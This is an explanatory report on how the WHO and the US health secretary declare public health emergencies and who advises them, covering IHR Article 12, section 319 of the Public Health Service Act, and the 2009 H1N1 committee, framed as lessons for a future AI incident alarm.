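# Expert committees and declaring officials in public health emergencies, and what their record suggests for AI

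## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when an outbreak of disease in one country endangers others. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a 2005 treaty that binds nearly every state, only the Director-General, who heads the WHO, can declare one. A panel of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, advises the Director-General on each event but cannot declare an emergency or end one.

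Any such alarm raises three questions: who assesses the evidence, who has the legal power to declare an emergency (the declaration authority), and what a declaration sets off. Under the Regulations, the affected government, WHO staff and the committee all assess the evidence, but only the Director-General can declare an emergency. A declaration mainly leads to advice that governments are free to ignore. An alarm for serious AI incidents would need its own answers to these questions, and the WHO procedure is a useful comparison because it is written down and has a record of use since 2009.

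### From a list of diseases to a general alarm

In 1951, WHO members adopted their first common rules on the international spread of disease. The rules covered six diseases, and by the 1990s a renamed version applied to only three, according to Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, asked for a revision. The revision was still unfinished in 2003 when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown disease, spread internationally. Reza Khabook's *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) traces the present treaty largely to that outbreak. The existing rules did not cover SARS, and states had no clear legal mechanism for acting together. The Assembly adopted the new Regulations in 2005, and they took effect in 2007.

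The drafters dropped the list. The Regulations now apply to any illness that could do significant harm to people, "irrespective of origin or source", so they can cover a chemical or radiological release as well as an infection. The drafters also created the PHEIC, which Article 1 defines as "an extraordinary event". The event must pose a public health risk to other states "through the international spread of disease" and "potentially require a coordinated international response". The definition sets no threshold of cases or deaths, but it does require that someone has determined the event to be a PHEIC under the treaty's own procedure. In law, therefore, no outbreak is a PHEIC, however bad, until the Director-General has decided that it is.

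Directors-General have declared nine.

| Year declared | Disease | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | H1N1 influenza | Worldwide |
| 2014 | Polio | Several countries |
| 2014 | Ebola | West Africa |
| 2016 | Zika and associated neurological complications | Chiefly the Americas |
| 2019 | Ebola | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 2020 | COVID-19 | Worldwide |
| 2022 | Mpox | Many countries |
| 2024 | Mpox | Democratic Republic of the Congo and other African countries |
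| 2026 | Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda |

Committees have also met on outbreaks that WHO never declared emergencies. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a 2023 presentation by a WHO official (Dolea), counts ten events that committees had considered by then, seven of which became PHEICs. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome, yellow fever in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Équateur in 2018. Mpox then returned, and WHO declared it an emergency for the second time in about two years (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*).

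The emergencies have varied widely in length. Zika's ended in the year it began, while COVID-19's lasted more than three years. The polio emergency began in May 2014 and was still running almost ten years later, when Nannini and Burci noted in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) that the polio committee itself had voiced concern about its duration.

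### Notification, assessment and the 48-hour rule

The procedure normally begins with the government of the country where the event is happening. Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a "decision instrument", a set of screening questions about how serious and unusual the event is, and how likely it is to spread abroad or disrupt travel and trade. If the answers point to a possible PHEIC, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. It must then keep sending WHO what it knows, including laboratory results, case and death counts, and the control measures it has taken. If the government has too little information to complete the screening, it has a weaker duty under Article 8 to keep WHO informed and consult it.

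A government may be slow to report an outbreak because the news can reduce trade and tourism, so the drafters allowed WHO to use other sources. WHO must first ask the government to verify these reports, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down an offer of help, WHO may still tell other states what it knows when the risk is large enough. Hardiman, writing from inside WHO after the treaty's first five years, reported that the focal points had mostly been supplying official information on events that WHO first learned of informally, such as through the press.

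WHO staff then make a rapid risk assessment. According to Dolea, in each assessment they now consider whether to refer the event to an Emergency Committee. Experts who reviewed the treaty's performance during COVID-19 had asked WHO to base that choice on a risk assessment and to publish how it decides. Article 12, which governs the declaration, and Articles 48 and 49, which govern the committee, set no deadline for this stage, so a Director-General who is in doubt can wait.

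Once the Director-General concludes that a PHEIC is occurring, Article 12(2) requires a consultation with the affected state or states about this "preliminary determination". If the state agrees, the Director-General then seeks the committee's views on temporary recommendations, the formal advice to governments that accompanies an emergency. If they do not agree within 48 hours, Article 12(3) requires the Director-General to follow the committee procedure in Article 49 before deciding whether there is an emergency. A government can thus argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. Objecting can delay the decision by two days plus the time it takes to assemble a committee, which may be short. Hardiman records that the first committee, in April 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it.

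### The committee and its members

The Director-General controls almost everything about an Emergency Committee except the views it gives. Its members come from the IHR Expert Roster, a standing list of specialists whom the Director-General appoints, and sometimes from WHO's other advisory panels. Each State Party (a state bound by the Regulations) may have one expert of its choice placed on the roster, and intergovernmental organisations may propose others. The Director-General picks committee members with the expertise the event requires, and must also aim for a fair spread across the regions of the world. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The Director-General also sets the agenda, supplies the documents, drafts the recommendations for the committee to comment on, and may add technical advisers. The committee cannot convene itself, because under Article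 48 it gives its views "at the request of the Director-General".

According to the membership lists in Dolea, the polio committee had eleven members and one adviser, the COVID-19 committee had eighteen members and twelve advisers, and the first mpox committee had sixteen members and eight advisers. Four of the eleven polio members also sat on the COVID-19 committee. Returning members already know the procedure, which helps when a meeting is called at two days' notice. The overlap also means that a fairly small group chosen by the Director-General has advised on very different diseases.

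Under WHO's general rules for expert advisory bodies, members declare their interests to the WHO secretariat, which assesses conflicts of interest and confidentiality for each meeting. Repeating the assessment makes sense because a committee can sit for years, during which a member's consultancies or research funding may change, as may the vaccines or drugs under discussion.

The committee now meets by video, and its members elect their own chair. The affected state has a right to present its case, and the Director-General must give it as much notice as necessary, but it cannot postpone the meeting to prepare. States have used this right regularly. Afghanistan and Pakistan, the two countries most involved in the polio emergency, had attended every meeting of the polio committee when Dolea described its work. A state that thinks its emergency is over may also propose that the Director-General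 end the declaration, and may present that proposal to the committee.

Afterwards the committee writes a short report with its advice. Articles 48 and 49 contain no voting rule for the Emergency Committee. By contrast, the Review Committee, a second expert body that the treaty creates for slower questions such as amendments, decides by majority, and its members may attach a dissenting report. The reviewers of the COVID-19 response advised WHO not to require consensus in the Emergency Committee and to record divergent views. Dolea says the Emergency Committee's reports now do this without naming who held each view.

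### What the Director-General must weigh

The committee's views go to the Director-General, who under Article 49(5) "shall make the final determination on these matters". Article 12(4) lists what the Director-General has to consider in reaching it:

- the information that the affected state has provided;
- the decision instrument in Annex 2, the same screening questions that the state used at the start;
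- the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- scientific principles, the evidence available and any other relevant information;
- an assessment of three risks: to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic.

The committee's advice is one of five items that the article requires the Director-General to consider, and the drafters assigned them no weights. The Director-General may follow the committee, overrule it, or decide when it is split. The first four items concern what is happening and how good the evidence is. The last adds the likely disruption of travel and trade, which depends on how governments will react as much as on the disease. Virologists have no special expertise on that point, which may be one reason the drafters left the final decision to an official who answers to governments.

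The same official decides when the emergency ends. For that decision Article 12(5) always requires the committee procedure, after consultation with the affected states.

### What a declaration sets off

A declaration obliges the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations. Article 18 lists the options, which range from no special measures to refusing entry to travellers and include medical examination, vaccination, contact tracing and quarantine. Under Article 17, the measures must not restrict traffic and trade, or intrude on people, more than any reasonably available alternative that gives the same protection. In the 2026 Ebola emergency, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sorted countries into groups by risk. It recommended screening departing travellers in the two affected states, and did not recommend that anyone else suspend flights or turn people away.

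These recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can renew them for up to three months at a time after asking the committee again, so each emergency in effect gets a regular review. The committee on the 2026 Ebola outbreak met in May and again on 18 August (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), and WHO (2026) updated the recommendations in late November after a further meeting. The emergency itself continues until the Director-General ends it.

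Temporary recommendations also may not continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, but for both polio and COVID-19 the Assembly endorsed their continuation. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency and the first mpox emergency in 2023, and some months later it replaced the temporary recommendations with standing recommendations. These are longer-term advice that requires no PHEIC, and Nannini and Burci note that no Director-General had used them before.

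Governments don't have to follow WHO's temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". A state may go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds, but it must explain any measures that significantly interfere with international traffic to WHO within 48 hours. WHO may then ask the state to reconsider, but cannot compel it to. Nannini and Burci add that the Regulations provide no mechanism for monitoring what governments do with the recommendations, and that WHO's annual reports give only aggregate figures, at most by region. Dolea mentions some monitoring through WHO's regional offices, and the 2026 Ebola recommendations include a request for quarterly reports, so there is somewhat more monitoring in practice than the Regulations provide for.

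A declaration also allows WHO to share with other states what a government has told it in confidence. Without one, WHO must generally withhold that information unless the disease has demonstrably spread or one of a few other exceptions applies. Once an emergency is declared, WHO can also offer the affected state further help, including international teams to assess the outbreak on the spot. Völkerrechtsblog cites research on COVID-19 which found that governments routinely invoked the PHEIC in executive decrees and that domestic courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. Although a PHEIC formally produces only advice, the Director-General's decision can therefore have wider effects.

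### Must the committee speak first?

Article 12 does not make clear whether the Director-General must consult the committee before any declaration, or only when the affected state objects. Under the second reading, if the state agrees, the Director-General need consult the committee only about the recommendations.

Paragraph 4 is the best evidence for the stricter reading. Under it, the Director-General "shall consider" five listed matters in determining whether an event is a PHEIC, including "the advice of the Emergency Committee", and there is no exception for cases in which the state agrees. The Director-General cannot consider that advice before the committee has given it. The phrase "preliminary determination" in paragraph 2 also fits this reading, since it implies a later, final one, and in Article 49 the "final determination" comes after the Director-General has received the committee's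 views. Article 48 also lists whether an event is a PHEIC first among the subjects on which the committee advises.

On the more permissive reading, the Director-General need not ask the committee whether there is an emergency if the state agrees that there is one. Under paragraph 2, when the two "are in agreement regarding this determination", the Director-General must "seek the views of the Committee" only "on appropriate temporary recommendations". Under paragraph 3, when they disagree, the determination itself must be made "in accordance with the procedure set forth in Article 49". The drafters would have had little reason to write two paths if every declaration had to pass through the committee. They did require the committee procedure without exception in paragraph 5, for ending an emergency. On this reading, paragraph 4 obliges the Director-General to consider the committee's advice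 where such advice exists.

For seventeen years the question had no practical importance, because every Director-General convened a committee first. In May 2026 the Director-General declared the Ebola emergency under paragraph 2, with the agreement of both affected states and before any committee had met. He described this step as the first of its kind in remarks published by WHO (2026). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists the matters he considered, which closely follow Article 12(4) but leave out the committee's advice.

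The permissive reading seems better because it gives paragraphs 2 and 3 different functions, and Völkerrechtsblog describes the procedure in the same way. The unqualified "shall consider" in paragraph 4 counts against it. A dispute between WHO and a state over the meaning of the Regulations goes to the World Health Assembly under Article 56, so governments rather than judges would have to settle it. They could have done so when they amended Article 12 in 2024. They changed the 2005 wording "the State Party in whose territory the event arises" to "the State(s) Party(ies) in whose territory(ies) the event is occurring", which provides for outbreaks in several countries at once, but they kept the phrases "on appropriate temporary recommendations" and "the advice of the Emergency Committee".

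The permissive reading also saves less time than it might seem to, because under either reading the Director-General needs the committee's views before issuing temporary recommendations. Declaring first lets the Director-General raise the alarm and publish informal advice immediately.

### The 2024 amendments

Dissatisfaction with the response to COVID-19 led to the amendments. The United States and forty other WHO members were the first to propose revisions, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). Negotiators eventually had more than 300 proposals to consider, and the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. These amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

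The amendments' most visible addition is the pandemic emergency, a level of alert above an ordinary PHEIC. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. It must have spread widely to and within several states, or be at high risk of doing so. It must be exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or be likely to. It must be causing, or threatening to cause, substantial social or economic disruption. Finally, it must require rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society. Immediately after determining that there is a PHEIC, the Director-General decides whether it is also a pandemic emergency, weighing the same five considerations and consulting the same committee. The Director-General judged that the Ebola emergency of 2026, the first PHEIC since the amendments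 took effect, did not reach this level.

It is hard to say what the higher level adds in law. Müller and Behrendt, in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, object that the amendments leave open whether a pandemic emergency has any legal consequences beyond those of a PHEIC. They are severe critics of WHO, but the text supports them on this point, because every duty or power that the Regulations attach to a pandemic emergency also applies to other PHEICs. Further consequences may come from the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025, which borrows the definition of a pandemic emergency and relies on the Director-General's determinations under Article 12 of the Regulations.

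A common complaint about the PHEIC is that it is binary, so WHO has no formal signal for an outbreak that is getting worse. Many governments had wanted a lower level of alert, and during the negotiations some proposed an "early action alert" for events below the threshold. The others rejected it. The one level that states added is above the PHEIC, so it cannot help anyone act sooner. WHO's secretariat has argued, in Dolea's presentation, that its notice to states that a committee is about to meet already serves as an alert.

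In one of the smaller changes, the Director-General must now send states the evidence supporting temporary recommendations and the names of the committee's members. The 2005 text required only the committee's views. A new part of Article 13 requires WHO to work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency, and to publish assessments of need. The recommendations remain non-binding. Nannini and Burci mention a proposal to delete "non-binding" from the treaty's definitions of them, but the amended Article 1 still contains the word.

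Amendments to the Regulations bind every State Party that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them did so because their constitutions require parliamentary approval, which they could not obtain before the deadline, and they intended to withdraw the rejection once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States refused for political reasons, mostly because they believed the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. The United States had endorsed the amendments in 2024 but rejected them in July 2025 (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). The amendments were due to take effect a year late, in September 2026, for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, because these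 states had earlier refused a shorter timetable for amendments.

States that maintain their rejection are still bound by the older text, including its rules on notification and its procedure for declaring a PHEIC, but they have not accepted the pandemic emergency as a category. If a Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, governments facing the same outbreak would be following different versions of the treaty.

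## How does the US health secretary declare an emergency, and whose advice is required?

In the United States, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a cabinet member who runs the federal health department (HHS), can declare a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The secretary must first consult "such public health officials as may be necessary", but chooses which officials to consult. The law doesn't require a standing committee of experts to meet or anyone to publish the advice.

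### The clauses of section 319

Section 319 is codified at 42 U.S.C. 247d. Subsection (a) lets the secretary declare an emergency if "a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency" or if such an emergency "otherwise exists", with significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks as examples. Both grounds depend on "public health emergency", which the section does not define. The WHO's Director-General must at least find an extraordinary event that endangers other states, but the secretary has no comparable test to meet.

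Secretaries have used this freedom widely. HHS's emergency office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), publishes a list of declarations going back to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Most are for hurricanes, floods and wildfires, and one is for the 2009 presidential inauguration. The list includes only four infectious disease epidemics: H1N1 influenza, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. In October 2026 HHS (2026) announced declarations for Florida and Alabama after Hurricane Isaias. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, a state does not have to request a declaration, and the secretary can make one before a hurricane reaches land.

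Congress added the main limits in 2002, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies*. A declaration ends after 90 days, or sooner if the secretary declares that the emergency is over. The secretary may renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts", so a renewal needs no new evidence. The secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of each declaration or renewal, but the notice does not have to set out the evidence. Congress has no vote under section 319, so it would have to pass a new law to end an emergency against the secretary's wishes.

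### Whom the secretary has to consult

The secretary makes the determination "after consultation", which suggests that some consultation is compulsory, but "as may be necessary" lets the secretary decide whose views are needed. The word "officials" suggests people in government, such as the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, so the secretary need not consult independent scientists.

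The declarations contain almost no information about this consultation. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. renewed the opioid emergency in March 2026 with a one-sentence document (HHS, 2026). He wrote that he had acted "after consultation with public health officials as necessary", but did not name the officials or report their advice. The only reason he gave was "the continued consequences of the opioid crisis".

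The National Biodefense Science Board is a standing panel that advises on outbreaks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The secretary appoints its thirteen members. HHS was looking for new members in October 2026, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026). The secretary may ask the board whether to declare an emergency, but section 319 does not require the secretary to do so.

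Congress did require a public explanation elsewhere in the same section. Subsection (f), added in 2016, lets the secretary suspend the federal paperwork rules that apply when an agency collects information from the public, for example through surveys. A secretary who does so must promptly post "a brief justification" on the HHS website. Subsection (a) does not require the secretary to explain the declaration of an emergency.

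### What a declaration unlocks

Once a declaration is in force, the secretary "may take such action as may be appropriate". HHS reads this as covering only action consistent with the secretary's other legal powers. Most of the resulting powers are administrative. The secretary can make grants, sign contracts, hire temporary staff without the usual competition and extend deadlines for reports. With the agreement of the Drug Enforcement Administration, the secretary can also loosen the rules on prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine. If a governor asks, state health workers whose salaries come from federal programmes can be reassigned to work on the emergency. This reassignment power expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

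A declaration may bring no new money. Section 319 creates a Public Health Emergency Fund. When Secretary Sylvia Burwell declared an emergency over Zika in Puerto Rico in August 2016, the fund had been empty since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Zika Outbreak Is Declared a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico*. Congress had not approved the $1.9 billion the administration had requested six months earlier. Burwell said the declaration allowed Puerto Rico to reassign some of its health staff and to seek federal grants to employ jobless people in mosquito control.

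The stronger emergency measures need separate legal acts, and some of them do not depend on section 319 at all.

| Measure | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, temporary hiring, extended deadlines | Section 319 declaration | Health secretary |
| Waivers of Medicare, Medicaid and medical privacy rules | Section 319 declaration and a presidential emergency or disaster declaration | Health secretary and president |
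| Emergency use of unapproved medical products | Separate declaration under food and drug law, then authorisation of each product | Health secretary, then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Protection from lawsuits over vaccines, drugs and devices | Declaration under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act | Health secretary |
| Federal disaster aid to states | Declaration under the Stafford Act, usually at a governor's request | President |
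| Bans on entry from places with dangerous disease | Order under sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act | CDC director |

ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary* lists further steps the secretary can take without a declaration, including imposing quarantine, releasing national medical stockpiles and deploying federal medical teams.

COVID-19 required several of these acts in turn. Secretary Alex Azar made the section 319 declaration on 31 January 2020 and the first determination for emergency use four days later. Hospitals could not get the Medicare waivers until President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the secretary made the declaration in April, but President Obama did not make his until October.

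The declarations also end separately. The section 319 emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023. Kennedy did not sign determinations to end the emergency-use declarations for COVID-19 drugs and devices until June 2026, as Mealey's reported in *HHS* (2026).

The health secretary can grant PREP Act protection before there is an emergency. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship had killed three people, Kennedy found "a credible risk of a future public health emergency". On that basis he shielded the makers and users of experimental treatments from most lawsuits. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) limits the protection to treatments for people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts. ASPR lists no section 319 declaration for that virus.

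### US declarations beside the WHO's

US secretaries have made section 319 declarations for four of the WHO's nine PHEICs.

| Event | WHO declaration | Section 319 declaration | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 26 April 2009 | 4 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | None | |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | None | |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 12 August 2016, Puerto Rico only | 3 |
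| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | None | |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 31 January 2020, effective 27 January | 13 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 4 August 2022 | 1 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | None | |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | None by 7 August 2026 | |

In all four cases the secretary declared an emergency after the WHO did, one day later for H1N1 and COVID-19, twelve days later for mpox and six months later for Zika. That order doesn't show that secretaries were following the WHO's lead. The secretary declared the Zika emergency when infections were rising steeply in Puerto Rico, which suggests that conditions at home mattered more. The US mpox emergency lapsed at the end of January 2023, more than three months before the WHO ended its own, while the two COVID-19 emergencies ended six days apart.

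Azar signed the COVID-19 declaration on 31 January 2020 but made it effective from 27 January, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). A timeline that uses only the effective date would wrongly place the American decision three days before the WHO's. Backdating is useful because Medicare waivers can apply from the start of the emergency period and so cover care that hospitals have already given.

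Secretaries still backdate emergency declarations. On 21 April 2026, Kennedy determined that an emergency had existed in Hawaii since 10 March, when severe storms began (HHS, 2026). He renewed that declaration on 8 June, 90 days after 10 March. HHS therefore seems to count the 90 days from the backdated start, although under section 319 they run from the date of the determination.

No secretary made a section 319 declaration for Ebola in 2014, even though doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States that autumn. ASPR's list of declarations has no entries between January 2013 and August 2016. HHS used other powers, including the PREP Act, under which it issued a declaration for experimental Ebola vaccines that December. The list also has no Ebola entry for 2026, up to its last item on 7 August.

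The main public measure in 2026 was an entry ban. From May, the CDC barred most foreign nationals who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, which the WHO had not recommended. The ban also covers lawful permanent residents. Each order lasts about a month, and the CDC lists five continuations between June and October. Another followed on 10 November, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC and DHS announce enhanced travel screening due to Ebola*.

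The legal basis for these orders is sections 362 and 365, so they needed no section 319 declaration. Section 319 mostly unlocks help for American hospitals and health departments, which had few or no Ebola patients in either outbreak. That is probably why secretaries did not declare an emergency, but they had no duty to explain the decision, and section 319 creates no record of it.

### How renewals accumulate

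The 90-day limit does little to constrain a secretary who wants to continue an emergency, as the opioid emergency shows. Acting Secretary Eric Hargan declared it on 26 October 2017 in response to deaths from prescription painkillers, heroin and fentanyl. By 4 June 2026, ASPR's list showed 35 renewals, made under presidents of both parties. ASPR describes it as the longest-running public health emergency in US history.

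Kennedy extended the opioid emergency in March 2025 while deaths were falling, as the title of New Hampshire Public Radio's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025) indicates. Opioids were still killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the fall did not prove that the emergency was over. But a secretary who renews an emergency does not have to say what level of deaths would be low enough to stop renewing it. ASPR defends the renewals by saying they have helped the government sustain its coordination, which is a reason to keep the powers but not evidence about the state of the crisis.

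Other laws can make a declaration harder to end. In March 2020 Congress required laboratories to report every COVID-19 test result until the secretary's emergency ended, so ending the emergency also meant losing a source of data. The WHO's emergencies do not expire, but the Director-General must consult the committee before renewing the recommendations that go with them. The secretary can renew a US emergency without consulting any committee.

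### Could Congress give experts the last word?

Congress could not simply transfer the secretary's decision to a panel of scientists, because the Constitution restricts who may exercise binding federal power. The Supreme Court applied that restriction to the US Preventive Services Task Force in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* on 27 June 2025. The task force is a group of sixteen volunteer experts who grade screening tests, preventive drugs and similar care. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must cover any service with an A or B grade at no cost to the patient. A Texas business and other plaintiffs, some of whom had religious objections to covering drugs that prevent HIV, argued that the task force's members held their posts unconstitutionally.

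The Constitution's Appointments Clause distinguishes principal officers from inferior officers. The president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers work under the direction and supervision of a principal officer, and Congress may let the head of a department appoint them. The Senate had not confirmed the Task Force's members, so they could hold office lawfully only if they were inferior officers.

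The Court held by six votes to three that they were. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the secretary's powers to remove the members at will and to review their recommendations and block them before they bind insurers. The statute requires the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure", but the majority found that this wording left both powers intact. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had never given the secretary the power to appoint the members.

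The experts' grades kept their legal force because a politically accountable official could overrule them. The Court was not considering emergencies, but the same reasoning would apply to a panel whose finding automatically triggered emergency powers. If the secretary could review the finding, the panel's decision would not be final. If no superior could review it, the members would almost certainly be principal officers. Such a panel is possible, but its members would owe their posts to the president, who would have to nominate them, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

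*Braidwood* leaves Congress much freer where experts only advise. Congress could require the secretary to consult a named panel, publish its advice and explain any departure from it, because the secretary would still make the decision. Congress chose to leave such duties out of section 319, and the Constitution did not require it to. Publishing the advice would not make the panel independent if the secretary could replace its members. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all seventeen members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

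### Speed, responsibility and missing advice

The usual argument for leaving the decision to one official is speed. A secretary can act within hours, without assembling a committee or waiting for a state's request. Responsibility is also clear, since one named person signs the declaration and answers for it to the president and Congress. For most declarations, an expert panel would add little. Deciding that hospitals in a hurricane's path need relief from Medicare rules requires no specialised scientific knowledge, and a mistaken declaration can lapse after 90 days.

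The defence is weaker for a new disease, when the evidence is uncertain and the secretary may have political reasons to declare an emergency or to avoid declaring one. After a WHO decision, outsiders can usually read the committee's advice and see whether the Director-General followed it, but after a section 319 declaration they can't tell whether the secretary accepted the officials' advice, overruled it or barely asked for it. Congress may not know either, because the notice it receives need not describe the consultation.

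Officials can act quickly without this secrecy. CDC's *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), the August renewal of the Ebola entry ban, took effect the day an official signed it and included ten pages of facts and legal reasons. The CDC reported that confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had risen from 1,873 to 4,318 in four weeks, cited its sources and opened a 15-day period for public comment. A reader can dispute that reasoning, for instance by asking why the ban covered South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases. A secretary could publish the same kind of account with a section 319 declaration, or within the 48 hours allowed for notifying Congress.

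### Advice after the US withdrawal from the WHO

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The process for declaring an emergency under section 319 stayed the same, because it never required the WHO's advice or agreement. But the withdrawal changed where the secretary's officials get their information. American scientists had served on Emergency Committees, and CDC staff had worked inside the WHO, where they could hear about an outbreak before any public report.

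The officials still use what the WHO publishes. The August order on Ebola cites the WHO's outbreak bulletins and a briefing by its Director-General, along with reports from the Congolese and Ugandan health ministries and the CDC's own data. The Andes virus declaration relies on the WHO's case counts. But the CDC issued travel notices for both countries affected by Ebola two days before the WHO declared an emergency on 17 May 2026.

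It is harder to know what information the officials no longer receive. The United States may still be entitled to what governments share in confidence under the International Health Regulations, because states outside the WHO can also be parties to them. The public record of 2026 does not support a claim as strong as that of Protect Our Care, a campaign group opposed to the administration, which says that the loss of WHO resources and of the US foreign aid agency has left the CDC "flying blind". KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that American funding for the outbreak had arrived at least as fast as in earlier ones. It also found that dealings with international partners had changed, and that the consequences of reorganising the US response were unknown.

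Vacancies in the federal health agencies may matter as much as the withdrawal. In June 2026 a group of Democratic senators warned of unfilled leadership posts and deep staff cuts across these agencies, according to IANS's *US Democrats warn Ebola threat amid HHS cuts* (2026). The law gives the CDC director the power to ban entry, but the Assistant Secretary for Health signed the August order. The senators politically oppose the administration, but their warning is directly relevant to section 319, because public health officials are the only people the secretary must consult.

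## What did the 2009 influenza emergency show about secret advice?

The WHO first used the emergency procedure in the International Health Regulations in response to a new influenza virus called H1N1, less than two years after the regulations took effect. Between April 2009 and August 2010, an Emergency Committee advised the Director-General, Margaret Chan, on decisions that affected vaccine sales worth billions of dollars. The WHO kept the members' names secret until the committee had finished its work. Independent reviewers later found no sign that drug companies had influenced the advice, but concluded that the secrecy had increased suspicion.

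### The emergency and the pandemic

The virus caused outbreaks in Mexico from February 2009. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States matched samples from Mexican patients to a virus found in two Californian children. The committee met by teleconference on 25 April. Officials from Mexico and the United States told the members that the virus was spreading between people well enough to cause outbreaks, not just isolated cases. The members agreed that a PHEIC was under way. Chan declared one that day and recommended only that all countries watch for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness and severe pneumonia. The US health secretary made a separate declaration the next day. These details come from the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine.

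The WHO also had an alert system for influenza that did not come from the treaty. Since 1999 it had published guidance on preparing for a pandemic, which set out the phases leading to one. A new edition went online on 25 April, the day the committee first met. Phase 5 meant that the virus was spreading between people in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required sustained community outbreaks in at least one country in another region. Neither phase depended on how ill the virus made people.

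| Date | Whom Chan consulted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Full committee | PHEIC declared, pandemic alert kept at Phase 3 |
| 27 April 2009 | Full committee | Phase 4 |
| 29 April 2009 | Chair, vice-chair and rapporteur | Phase 5 |
| 11 June 2009 | Full committee | Phase 6 |
| 10 August 2010 | Full committee | End of Phase 6 and of the PHEIC |

On 11 June Chan said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients were recovering fully, often without treatment. The WHO moved to its highest alert level while telling the public that the disease was usually mild. Both messages were correct under the phase definitions but hard to explain together.

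### What Phase 6 set off

Phase 6 mattered more to the vaccine industry than the April declaration, which did not commit any government to buy anything. Some governments had signed advance contracts with manufacturers that took effect when the WHO declared phase 6. The investment bank JP Morgan estimated the industry's vaccine profits from the pandemic at $7 billion to $10 billion. An editorial in the medical journal BMJ, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), blamed the declaration for "panic buying" of vaccines and antiviral drugs, and noted that Poland had declined to join in.

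Phase 6 can't account for all of that spending. Britain, France and Canada had placed large vaccine orders well before 11 June, according to PharmiWeb, a trade site summarising reporting by the journal *Nature*. Some of the later waste arose because governments had planned for two doses per person, and trials then showed that one was usually enough. By the time supplies were plentiful, the public in some countries had also lost interest.

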